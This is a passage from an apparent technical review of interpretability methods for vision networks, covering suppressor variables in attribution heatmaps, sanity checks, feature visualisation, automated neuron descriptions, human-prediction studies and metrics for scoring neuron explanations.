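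In a picture with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −1.5, the vase contributes 0.70 × 0.2 ≈ 0.14 to the score and the wall contributes −0.71 × −1.5 ≈ 1.07, which is nearly nine tenths of the total. Input×Gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and the basic LRP rule all give exactly these contributions.

Using the wall still makes the model more accurate. The vase is slightly brighter than average, but x₁ = 0.2 alone makes white only 62% likely. The wall shows that the room is dim, so the lighting should have lowered x₁ by about 1.01 × 1.5 ≈ 1.52. Correcting for that gives 0.2 + 1.52 = 1.72, which makes white more than 99.99% likely. Over all pictures, the correction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and the error rate from 13% to 3%.

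So x₂ is useless alone but informative once x₁ is known, because for a given vase brightness, a darker wall points to a whiter vase. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe suppression as a form of collider bias, an association that appears between two independent causes among cases with the same effect. The vase's colour and the lighting are independent, but both affect x₁. Martin and Haufe argue that measuring the importance of inputs that work together therefore requires knowing what causes what.

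Example B has no leftover noise. The first input is x₁ = y − x₂, and x₂ is again independent of y. The best linear model is f = x₁ + x₂, which always equals y. If y = 1 and x₂ = 5, then x₁ = −4, and the contributions are −4 and 5. So x₂ gets a large share of a score that is independent of it over all the data.

Haufe and colleagues use this example to question what it means for a model to "use" an input. The answer depends on whether the other input changes too. If someone edits x₂ from 5 to 6 in the stored data and leaves x₁ alone, the score rises from 1 to 2. If x₂ changes to 6 in the world, x₁ falls to −5 and the score stays at 1. Similarly, darkening only the wall in an image file is a different experiment from dimming the lamp and taking the photograph again.

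Many methods assign importance to the suppressor in these problems. Haufe and colleagues list several, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores around one image, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. Tests that evaluate a heatmap by removing its brightest inputs have the same weakness. Setting x₂ to zero in Example A raises the error rate from 3% back to 13%, so a removal test scores a heatmap higher for highlighting x₂.

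Haufe and colleagues suggest that in photographs the lighting, the weather, or an object that partly covers the one of interest could be a suppressor. For example, a curtain may hang as often in front of vases as in front of jugs. A model that tells vases from jugs may still need to recognise the curtain in order to discount the pixels it covers, so a heatmap could be bright on the curtain.

### Images with known answers

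Because a two-input example is much simpler than a photograph, researchers have also made test images in which they choose which pixels carry information about the class. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) used images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class controlled two blobs on the left, one above the other. A second pattern, unrelated to the class, added blobs at the upper left and the upper right. The two patterns overlapped at the upper left, where a classifier could remove the second pattern by using the blob at the upper right.

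They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and scored the heatmaps by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen class-related pixel ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect heatmap gives 1. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and two methods that shuffle an input's values levelled off near 0.6. LRP did moderately well, as did SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. In the example heatmaps, LRP gave much more importance to the upper right, which was unrelated to the class, than to the lower left, which contained only signal.

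*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the idea to non-linear problems and tested 16 attribution methods on three network architectures and three kinds of background. The informative pixels form tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares. In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they change the background in the same direction or in opposite directions. In another task, the shapes vary in position and rotation. One kind of background has independent noise at every pixel. Another has smoothed noise, so nearby pixels vary together and background pixels around a shape can act as suppressors.

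In some settings, a Laplace filter, which marks edges in the image without using the model, did better than nearly all the attribution methods. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) explains that the tetrominoes have sharp outlines, which make the informative pixels unusually easy to find with an edge filter. The result is therefore poor evidence for edge filters, but it shows that some heatmaps added little to what was already visible in the image.

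### When crediting the suppressor is correct

In Example A, the wall did add 1.07 to the score, so a method that reports this is right about the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish the inputs that influence a model's decision from the inputs associated with the target. In their version of the example, both inputs influence the decision, but only x₁ is associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues also accept that most attribution methods aim to find the inputs that a model uses.

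Crediting the suppressor is therefore correct when the goal is to find what moved one score, but it is a mistake to read the attribution as evidence about the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model corrects the marker for sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the score may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

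A researcher can avoid this error without a new attribution method by checking separately whether the highlighted property is associated with the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that combining a model with simple statistical tests of each input can distinguish suppressors from informative inputs that the model uses. The distinction matters because a model that relies on a confound may fail once the confound no longer occurs with the label, whereas removing a useful suppressor can make a sound model worse.

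The statistical association property is also too strict for some combinations. In the XOR task, any one pixel of the T is equally likely to be raised or lowered in either class, so it is independent of the label. Read literally, the property would forbid giving that pixel importance, even though the T and the L together determine the class. For units that respond to combinations, testing each image property separately could therefore dismiss both parts of the cause.

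Neurons and SAE features have no labels of their own, so applying the argument to them requires a substitute. The nearest one is the property named in the explanation. For the vase unit, the question is whether wall brightness is associated with the presence of a vase. If it isn't, a heatmap that highlights the wall is no reason to rename the unit a wall unit.

### Methods designed to ignore suppressors

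An older method called Pattern replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In Example A the two inputs have a covariance of 0.506, so for x₂ this gives

Cov(x₂, f) ≈ 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 ≈ 0.

The model has already removed the lighting from its output, so the output no longer varies with the wall, and the suppressor gets no importance. In the experiment with 8 by 8 images, Pattern's heatmaps had an AUROC close to 1.

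Gjølbye and colleagues extend Pattern to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model to the scores around one image, as LIME does. It then computes the covariance between each input and that linear model's output, giving more weight to training images that resemble the one under study. Gjølbye and colleagues use the fitted model's output rather than the true label because using the label would explain the task, not the model.

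On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, however, edge filters matched or beat it. The team also tried brain scans with artificial lesions, where the model had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. They measured how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions and what share of it fell outside them, with lower values being better for both. They computed both measures for the whole heatmap and again using only areas with importance above 0.9.

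| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, top areas | Share outside, top areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

PatternLocal has the best distance when only the top areas count, but is behind integrated gradients in the other three columns. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They point out that integrated gradients had a standard deviation of 0.428 in the last column, so its top areas were sometimes right and sometimes entirely wrong. They also tuned the methods' settings against the known answers, which nobody has for an ordinary photograph.

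PatternLocal is also limited because it compares the same position across many images. That works for brain scans, which have a standard layout. In ordinary photographs, the middle may show a vase in one and a dog in the next, and Gjølbye and colleagues concede that the method may fail on such images. It would probably be of little use for the flower picture.

### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

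The success of edge filters raises the more basic worry that a heatmap might look much the same for any network, in which case it cannot explain why this one gave a high score. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers and comparing the heatmaps before and after. They randomised all the layers at once, added one layer at a time, or randomised a single layer and left the rest intact. A second test compares the heatmaps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

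According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were independent of the weights and the training data. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images used. Both Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A likely reason is that trained and random networks both tend to react to the prominent object when a picture has just one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original test to a transformer called HiT and found little similarity between its heatmaps before and after randomisation.

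Passing the test is only a first step towards showing that a heatmap correctly identifies the pixels that produced a score. For the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. In Example A, the gradient passes easily but still gives the suppressor the larger weight. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether a highlighted input is associated with the label.

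Clark, Oliveira and colleagues made a subtler comparison, between networks that had all learned the same task but differed in what they had learned about a watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The networks from the first setting did rely on the watermark, as their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on pictures like those they were trained on but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

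The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in every setting. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the network had learned from an informative or uninformative watermark explained at most 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most importance.

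Pixel brightness seems to account for part of this. The team repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about as well, but the watermark now lowered the importance that LRP's ε-rule assigned to its area. This fits the rule, which multiplies each weight by the input's value and so favours large numbers.

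Clark, Oliveira and colleagues conclude that attribution depends more on how visually prominent an image structure is than on what the network has learned. They tested one type of convolutional network, with attribution methods at their default settings. They also took the absolute value of each pixel's importance, so positive and negative contributions that cancel in the score still counted. A network that subtracts an uninformative watermark uses the watermark's pixels, and a network that has never seen a watermark may also use them if it responds to the watermark as an anomaly. Assigning some importance to those pixels can therefore be correct as an account of the score. But a bright watermark in such a heatmap gives almost no help in deciding whether the network uses it as evidence for the label.

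### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Even a heatmap that depends on the right model may not show how the score would respond to a change in the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients has both properties. For such methods, any attribution for an input is compatible with any behaviour of the score near that input, because some model will have both.

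A single input is enough to see how this can happen. Take a baseline of 0, an input of x = 2 and the two models

f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = 2x − 0.75x².

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x to 2.1 increases f to 1.05 and lowers g to 0.89. If x is the brightness of the petals, we can't tell from an attribution of 1 whether brighter petals would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test relying on the attribution alone may do no better than random guessing.

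The theorem covers all models in a broad class, including some very odd ones, so it does not estimate how often attributions mislead in this way on real networks. Changing the petals and computing the score again still shows the effect of that change. The gradient, which is not complete, also distinguishes the two models here, since it is 0.5 for f and −1 for g. The theorem limits the conclusions an attribution can support about the cause of one score, and it limits conclusions about what a unit responds to in general even more, because those depend on how the score behaves across many images.

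*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs, such as flowers and vases in many photographs, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Two equally accurate networks trained on the same photographs may rely on different properties, one on vases and the other on flowers. A stable and complete ranking would put the two in the same order for both networks, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

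As a remedy, it proposes averaging attributions over many trained networks. This helps show what networks trained on these photographs tend to rely on. But someone tracing a spike is studying one particular network and doesn't need attributions to be stable across training runs, as long as nobody assumes that the result will hold after retraining. Averaging could even hide the cause of the spike. Flowers and vases might receive about equal attribution on average, even though the network that produced the spike relies on flowers alone.

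## High-scoring images and what people infer from them

A heatmap can show which part of an image a score came from, but someone still has to suggest which property of that part mattered. Most suggestions come from looking at other images with high scores. Researchers rank a large collection of photographs by that score and look for what the top few, often nine, have in common. They may also study the lowest-scoring photographs, or synthesise an image that scores as high as possible. In some projects, a program compares the images and proposes a description.

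### What the top images leave open

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a unit that scores high for a picture of a bird on a branch. The picture doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, and more pictures of birds on branches won't help.

Vases and flowers raise the same problem. Suppose that 95% of the vase pictures in a collection contain flowers, and 95% of the flower pictures contain a vase. If a unit responds only to vases, the chance that all of its nine top pictures also contain flowers is 0.95⁹, or 63%. If it responds only to flowers, the chance that all nine also contain a vase is also 63%. Nine pictures of flowers in vases therefore give no reason to prefer either explanation. A hundred top pictures would almost certainly include a few exceptions, though a viewer who already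 believed the unit responded to vases might dismiss them as noise.

Pictures that contain only one of the two properties are more useful. Here are the scores that four possible units would give:

| Picture | Responds to vases | Responds to flowers | Adds the two | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in a vase | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Empty vase | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Flowers, no vase | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
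| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The useful low-scoring pictures are those that contain a vase or flowers. Most pictures at the bottom of the ranking, such as those of cars and beaches, contain neither and don't help much. Middling scores also matter because they are the only sign of a unit that adds the two properties.

The top nine images can also leave out part of what a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit that responds to both human and lion faces, and the top nine images for a unit like that could easily all be human faces. The top images don't make it easy to guess what lowers a score, either. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 participants looked at a unit's high-scoring images and then tried to pick out new images with the highest and lowest scores. They did well on the highest but found the lowest difficult.

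### Synthesising an image that scores high

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, avoids the limits of a photograph collection by making a new image. The researcher starts from random noise x₀ and repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂f(xₜ)/∂xₜ.

Here ε is a small step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. Many researchers hoped the synthesised image would contain only what causes a high score. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear on dog faces in photographs, but an image synthesised for an eye unit could show only the eyes.

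Adjusting an image to raise a score, with no further constraint, usually produces fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show a noise pattern that a classifier labels "bell pepper", though no person would see a pepper in it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score without forming a visible object. A similar problem occurs when the starting image is a photograph. For example, a barely altered picture of a school bus can get the label "ostrich".

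Researchers therefore add a penalty R for unnatural images and maximise f(x) − R(x). One common penalty, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas over speckle. Some methods instead blur the image slightly at each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that still raise the score after these changes get stronger. A stronger constraint uses a second network G, trained to turn a list h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The researcher adjusts h to raise f(G(h)), which rules out any image that G cannot produce.

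These constraints make the images easier to recognise, but they also influence what appears in them. If a generator was trained on photographs in which flowers usually stand in vases, it may add a vase to an image made for a unit that responds only to flowers. This would reintroduce the confound that the researcher wanted to avoid. Different random starting images also tend to produce similar results, so a unit that responds to several things may appear to respond to only one.

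Even the image that truly maximizes a unit's score can be unrepresentative of what the unit detects. Leavitt and Morcos (discussed below) retell an example from Huszár about a unit that detects random noise. Each pixel in the noise varies around mid-grey, which is its most probable value. The most probable image is therefore a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that the unit detects.

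A synthesised image may also get its high score through unusual processing in the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that when the network Inception-V1 computes class scores, it processes synthesised and natural images very differently in most of its layers. The paper also proved that for every function a viewer interprets correctly from synthesised images, there is a related function that the same viewer would interpret wrongly. The proof doesn't rule out people being right about particular units, so experiments are needed to measure how often they are.

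### From images to words

Programs that describe units need a set of images and a list of possible descriptions. Network Dissection, an early method, uses photographs in which people have outlined and named objects, parts and textures. It marks where a unit scores above a threshold and chooses the name whose outlines overlap most with those areas. Compositional explanations, introduced by Mu and Andreas in 2020, extend the search to logical combinations such as "cat OR dog", which suit units that respond to unrelated things. Both methods usually describe only the highest scores. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of compositional explanations that splits a unit's scores into five ranges and finds a separate combination for each, so it also covers middling scores.

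A fixed list of names can't describe something that nobody put on the list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, addressed this with MILAN, which writes short captions. It takes the 15 highest-scoring images for a unit, with the high-scoring regions marked, and looks for the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

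E is the set of marked images, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for units in general. The subtraction, with λ = 0.2, favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would call a set "text" with probability 0.20 and "text on screens" with probability 0.12, but use these descriptions for units in general with probabilities 0.05 and 0.001. On the first term alone, "text" scores higher. With the subtraction, "text" scores −1.01 and "text on screens" scores −0.74, so the more specific description scores higher.

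To estimate the probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 units in seven models. They then compared MILAN's captions with human descriptions for four networks left out of its training, using BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. But the people who wrote the descriptions had also seen only top images, so the comparison measures how closely MILAN's descriptions of those images match people's, and both could be wrong about what the unit responds to. One of the neurons responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone, and no set of top images can establish that grass alone is insufficient.

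Concept induction uses low-scoring images too. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied it to 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier. For each neuron, they found the highest score over 1,370 photographs. Images with at least 80% of that score became positive examples, images with at most 20% became negative examples, and they left out everything in between. A reasoning program then searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for the label with the best coverage:

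coverage = (positives that fit the label + negatives that don't) / all examples.

Neuron 1's highest score was 10.90, so its positives scored at least 8.72 and its negatives at most 2.18. The best label was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994, but "bushes" reached 0.993. Such high values can mean little if negatives greatly outnumber positives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a label that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.99.

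Dalal and colleagues treated the labels as hypotheses and tested them on new pictures from Google Images. They counted a picture as activating a neuron if its score reached 80% of the neuron's highest score, and they confirmed a label if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. "Crosswalk" passed, with 165 of its 186 pictures activating the neuron, and so did the labels of 19 other neurons. The label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998 in the original photographs, but under 4% of its new pictures activated the neuron.

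This rule does not account for how a neuron responds to other pictures. The label "central reservation", the strip between two carriageways, passed because 96% of its pictures activated the neuron, but so did 85% of the pictures for other labels. A further test on held-out pictures compared the two groups, and 19 of the 20 neurons scored significantly higher for their own label.

Dalal and colleagues call their cut-offs ad hoc, and the published figures raise doubts about how they applied them. Of the held-out crosswalk pictures, 91% reportedly scored at least 8.72, but the median score was 4.13, so the two figures can't both be right. The percentages may count every score above zero, which would make a label much easier to confirm than under the stated rule.

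### Can people predict the effect of a change?

If people learn from example images what causes a unit's score, they should be able to predict how the score changes when someone covers part of a picture. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using channels from nine layers of Inception-V1. They made two copies of a photograph with a very high score and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the score most in one copy and where it lowered the score least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher score.

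Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference material:

- nine synthesised images
- the nine natural photographs with the highest scores
- five natural photographs and four synthesised images
- natural photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch
- no reference images.

The results come from 250 crowd workers, 50 in each condition, who passed attention and quality checks. Each completed 18 main trials. Two of the researchers also completed every trial in every condition, to show what motivated experts could achieve.

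Guessing would score 50%. Participants without reference images scored 60%, those with synthesised images 67%, and those in the other three conditions between 66% and 67%. Only the condition without images differed significantly from the rest. The margins of error were three to five percentage points, so synthesised images could have a small advantage that the experiment missed, but it showed no sign of the large advantage their supporters expected. The researchers scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, which suggests that carelessness was not the main problem.

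People could achieve most of the above-chance accuracy without knowing anything about the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible gave 63% accuracy, and so did choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. With reference images of any kind, people scored about four points higher than that. The task was fairly easy in one respect, because it compared the most and least damaging positions for the square, but people who had studied a unit's top images were still wrong about a third of the time. Accuracy varied widely between units and tended to be higher when the two copies had very different scores.

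The experiment shows that looking at the highest-scoring images, natural or synthesised, is an unreliable way to find the cause of a high score. It doesn't show that people never find the cause, because it used only one network and squares of one size, which often cannot cover exactly the part that matters.

### Whether the result has held

Newer visualisations have done better on the same kind of task. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps the strengths of an image's coarse and fine patterns at levels typical of photographs while raising the score. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports the same experiment, 174 people judged covered images for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. MACO images helped significantly more than images made with the older method that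 Zimmermann and colleagues had tested. The older method did not differ significantly from the control condition. Units in the vision transformer were the hardest to predict, and the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times higher for ResNet-50 than for the transformer.

So the 2021 result holds for the older visualisations but not for every later method. *VITAL* (2025) also reports user studies in which its images did better than those of earlier visualisation methods. Neither result shows whether the new images would help people predict the effect of covering part of a picture better than natural photographs do.

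In a simpler task, participants see reference images for a unit and choose which of two new photographs scores higher. They have consistently chosen more accurately when the reference images were natural photographs than when they were the older synthesised images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) reported this advantage. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with natural photographs, and did better with them than with synthesised images in every model tested with both. Larger models and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand.

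That 80% was for pairs taken from the very top and bottom of the ranking. For two models, the team repeated the task with less extreme photographs, from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of scores and their low-scoring counterparts. Accuracy had already fallen sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthesised images it was close to guessing there. The distribution of scores had no separate peak at the top, so there was no obvious switch to a different kind of response. People had apparently learned to recognise the extremes without learning what the unit does in general.

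Part of the 80% may not reflect any understanding of what causes high scores. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the top reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about those causes. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could reject a photograph because it resembled the low-scoring examples, without knowing what the unit responds to.

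Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw a synthesised image and nine high-scoring photographs with heatmaps, then either clicked where they expected an SAE feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicking scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which was trained without labels, to 86 for a model trained on labelled categories. Features active in small, well-defined regions were generally easier to interpret.

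Participants judged their own understanding poorly. They gave DINOv2's features the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, although these features came last in the clicking task and in how well people's descriptions agreed. Confidence had no clear link to accuracy across the models, but this finding is tentative because there were only six. The description scores also depended on how well the words matched the top images, so a flower feature described as "vase" could still score well.

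A small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues tested separately whether people could name a feature and whether they could predict its scores. For each of two features, people looked at five top images and named what they had in common, then rated the feature's activity in parts of new images, half of them high-scoring and half random. Most people correctly named "branches" for one feature and "water" for the other. Their ratings correlated with the true scores at 0.51 and 0.63 on average, with considerable variation between people. Two features are too few for general conclusions, but the survey shows that people can name a feature reasonably well and still predict its scores imperfectly.

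### Stating a prediction that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that images like these can make people feel strongly that they understand a unit, whether or not the images represent it faithfully. Someone who inspects them by eye can also choose the examples that fit an explanation they already favour. Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition as a source of hypotheses but want researchers to turn each hypothesis into a specific prediction that could fail, and then test it.

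Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a vague claim testable, using the claim that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function. A prediction that such neurons exist could be proved wrong, but finding them would not show that they matter. A better prediction is that switching them off will lower accuracy. An even better one is that switching off curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos add a rival prediction: if the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, removing one of those directions should do more damage than switching off selective neurons.

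To test whether the vase unit responds to vases, a researcher could predict that at least 80% of pictures of empty vases will score above the threshold and at most 5% of pictures of flowers without vases will. If the unit responds to flowers instead, the results should be roughly the opposite. A researcher who writes the prediction down before looking at the scores can't later explain away the empty vases that score low.

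Some later work meets this standard. The experiments with covered squares and new photographs required predictions that could be wrong, and many were wrong. Dalal and colleagues tested their labels on new pictures and rejected most of them, although there are problems with their percentages.

Other studies still test only whether a description fits the images it was based on. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), raters judged on a five-point scale whether a description fitted most of a neuron's top ten images. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether a feature was interpretable. A unit that responds to flowers but is labelled "vase" could pass both tests.

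Oikarinen and colleagues criticise ratings of this kind because they leave out lower scores and don't test whether other images that fit the description score high. Cost may be one reason the practice persists. They estimate that having three people label every image in a large collection for one description would cost about $600, although careful sampling makes it far cheaper. Labels would still not show whether a feature affects the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work that calls for establishing this through controlled interventions on the feature, as well as examining its top images.

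## Testing rival explanations on labelled images

Checking a prediction about empty vases and loose flowers requires images labelled for both properties and a measure of how well the labels match the unit's scores. Researchers have used many measures, and some give a perfect result to a wrong explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, shows that evaluations from 19 studies have the same basic form. Each takes a list of scores f₁, …, fₙ for n images and a list of labels c₁, …, cₙ for one property, and applies a metric, a formula that turns the two lists into one number. A label is 1 if the image has the property, 0 if it doesn't, and something in between if raters disagree. Labels can come from people, an existing annotated collection, another model, or the prompts behind generated images. The images should be different from the ones that suggested the explanation,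 since an explanation nearly always fits those.

### Metrics for comparing scores with labels

Some metrics need yes-or-no scores, so the researcher counts a score as high if it is in, for example, the top 5%. Let H be the number of high-scoring images, P the number of images with the property, and B the number that have the property and also score high. Then

recall = B/H, precision = B/P, and intersection over union (IoU) = B/(H + P − B).

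Recall is the share of high-scoring images that have the property, so it tests whether the unit scores high only when the property is present. Precision is the share of images with the property that score high, so it tests whether the unit scores high whenever the property is present. IoU tests both, because it falls if either the high-scoring set H or the property set P includes images that the other leaves out.

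Papers differ in which measure they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the score, while researchers who treat the unit as a detector of the property use the two names the other way round.

Correlation uses the scores themselves, without a threshold:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / (s_f s_c),

where f̄ and c̄ are the averages and s_f and s_c the standard deviations. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly with the labels, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

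The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is designed for labels that are probabilities. The researcher starts with the images most likely to have the property, lowers the cut-off step by step, and computes recall and precision each time:

AUPRC = Σᵢ (recallᵢ − recallᵢ₋₁) × precisionᵢ.

With yes-or-no labels there are only two steps, one for the images with the property and one for all the images. The formula then becomes recall × precision + (1 − recall) × H/n.

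Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the first three metrics with six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit scores high on the dogs and the cat, so the correct explanation is "pet". The last two columns show the results of the other formulas on the same pictures.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
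| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |

The label "animal" is too broad but has the same perfect recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same perfect precision. IoU, AUPRC and correlation are each perfect only for "pet", although correlation is undefined for "animal" because a label that never varies has a standard deviation of zero.

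Raters who judge whether a description fits a unit's top images measure only recall, so a label as broad as "animal" would get full marks if those images all showed animals. The 80% rule that concept induction uses to confirm labels tests only precision. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), a unit labelled "snowy mountain" passed because 95% of snowy mountain pictures activated it, but 53% of other pictures did too. If 1% of the images in a collection showed snowy mountains, they would make up less than 2% of the images that activate this unit.

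IoU became a standard metric in 2017, when Bau and colleagues used it in Network Dissection to measure the overlap between outlined properties and a unit's high-scoring areas. Oikarinen and colleagues later included a version of Network Dissection in an automated comparison, as part of their study of crowd-sourced ratings. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the units of a convolutional classifier and 0.03 with those of a vision transformer, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the best method. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that its list of labels lacks the animal species that late layers of these classifiers respond to. It was also at a disadvantage on the transformer because it is designed for units that produce a map of scores, and the transformer's units give one number per image.

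### Removing and adding labels

To find out which metrics are reliable, Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately made good explanations worse and checked whether each metric's score fell. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the positive labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, which makes it too broad. They recorded how often each score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for units in eight sets of vision and language models. They also ran both tests on simulated units that matched a property exactly.

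Another experiment used units, mostly class scores, whose correct explanations the researchers already knew. They paired each unit with its correct explanation and many wrong ones, computed the metric for each pair, and measured how well the metric ranked the correct pairs above the rest.

| Metric | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
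| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.6722 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.8039 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.7215 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.8140 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.8406 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.8765 |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.6606 |

The ranking column gives an AUPRC, where 1 means that every correct pair ranked above every wrong one. The 0.8765 for correlation therefore measures how well correlation ranked the pairs, not how strongly scores and labels were correlated. Precision fell in about half of the missing-labels tests because deleting labels at random raises it about as often as it lowers it.

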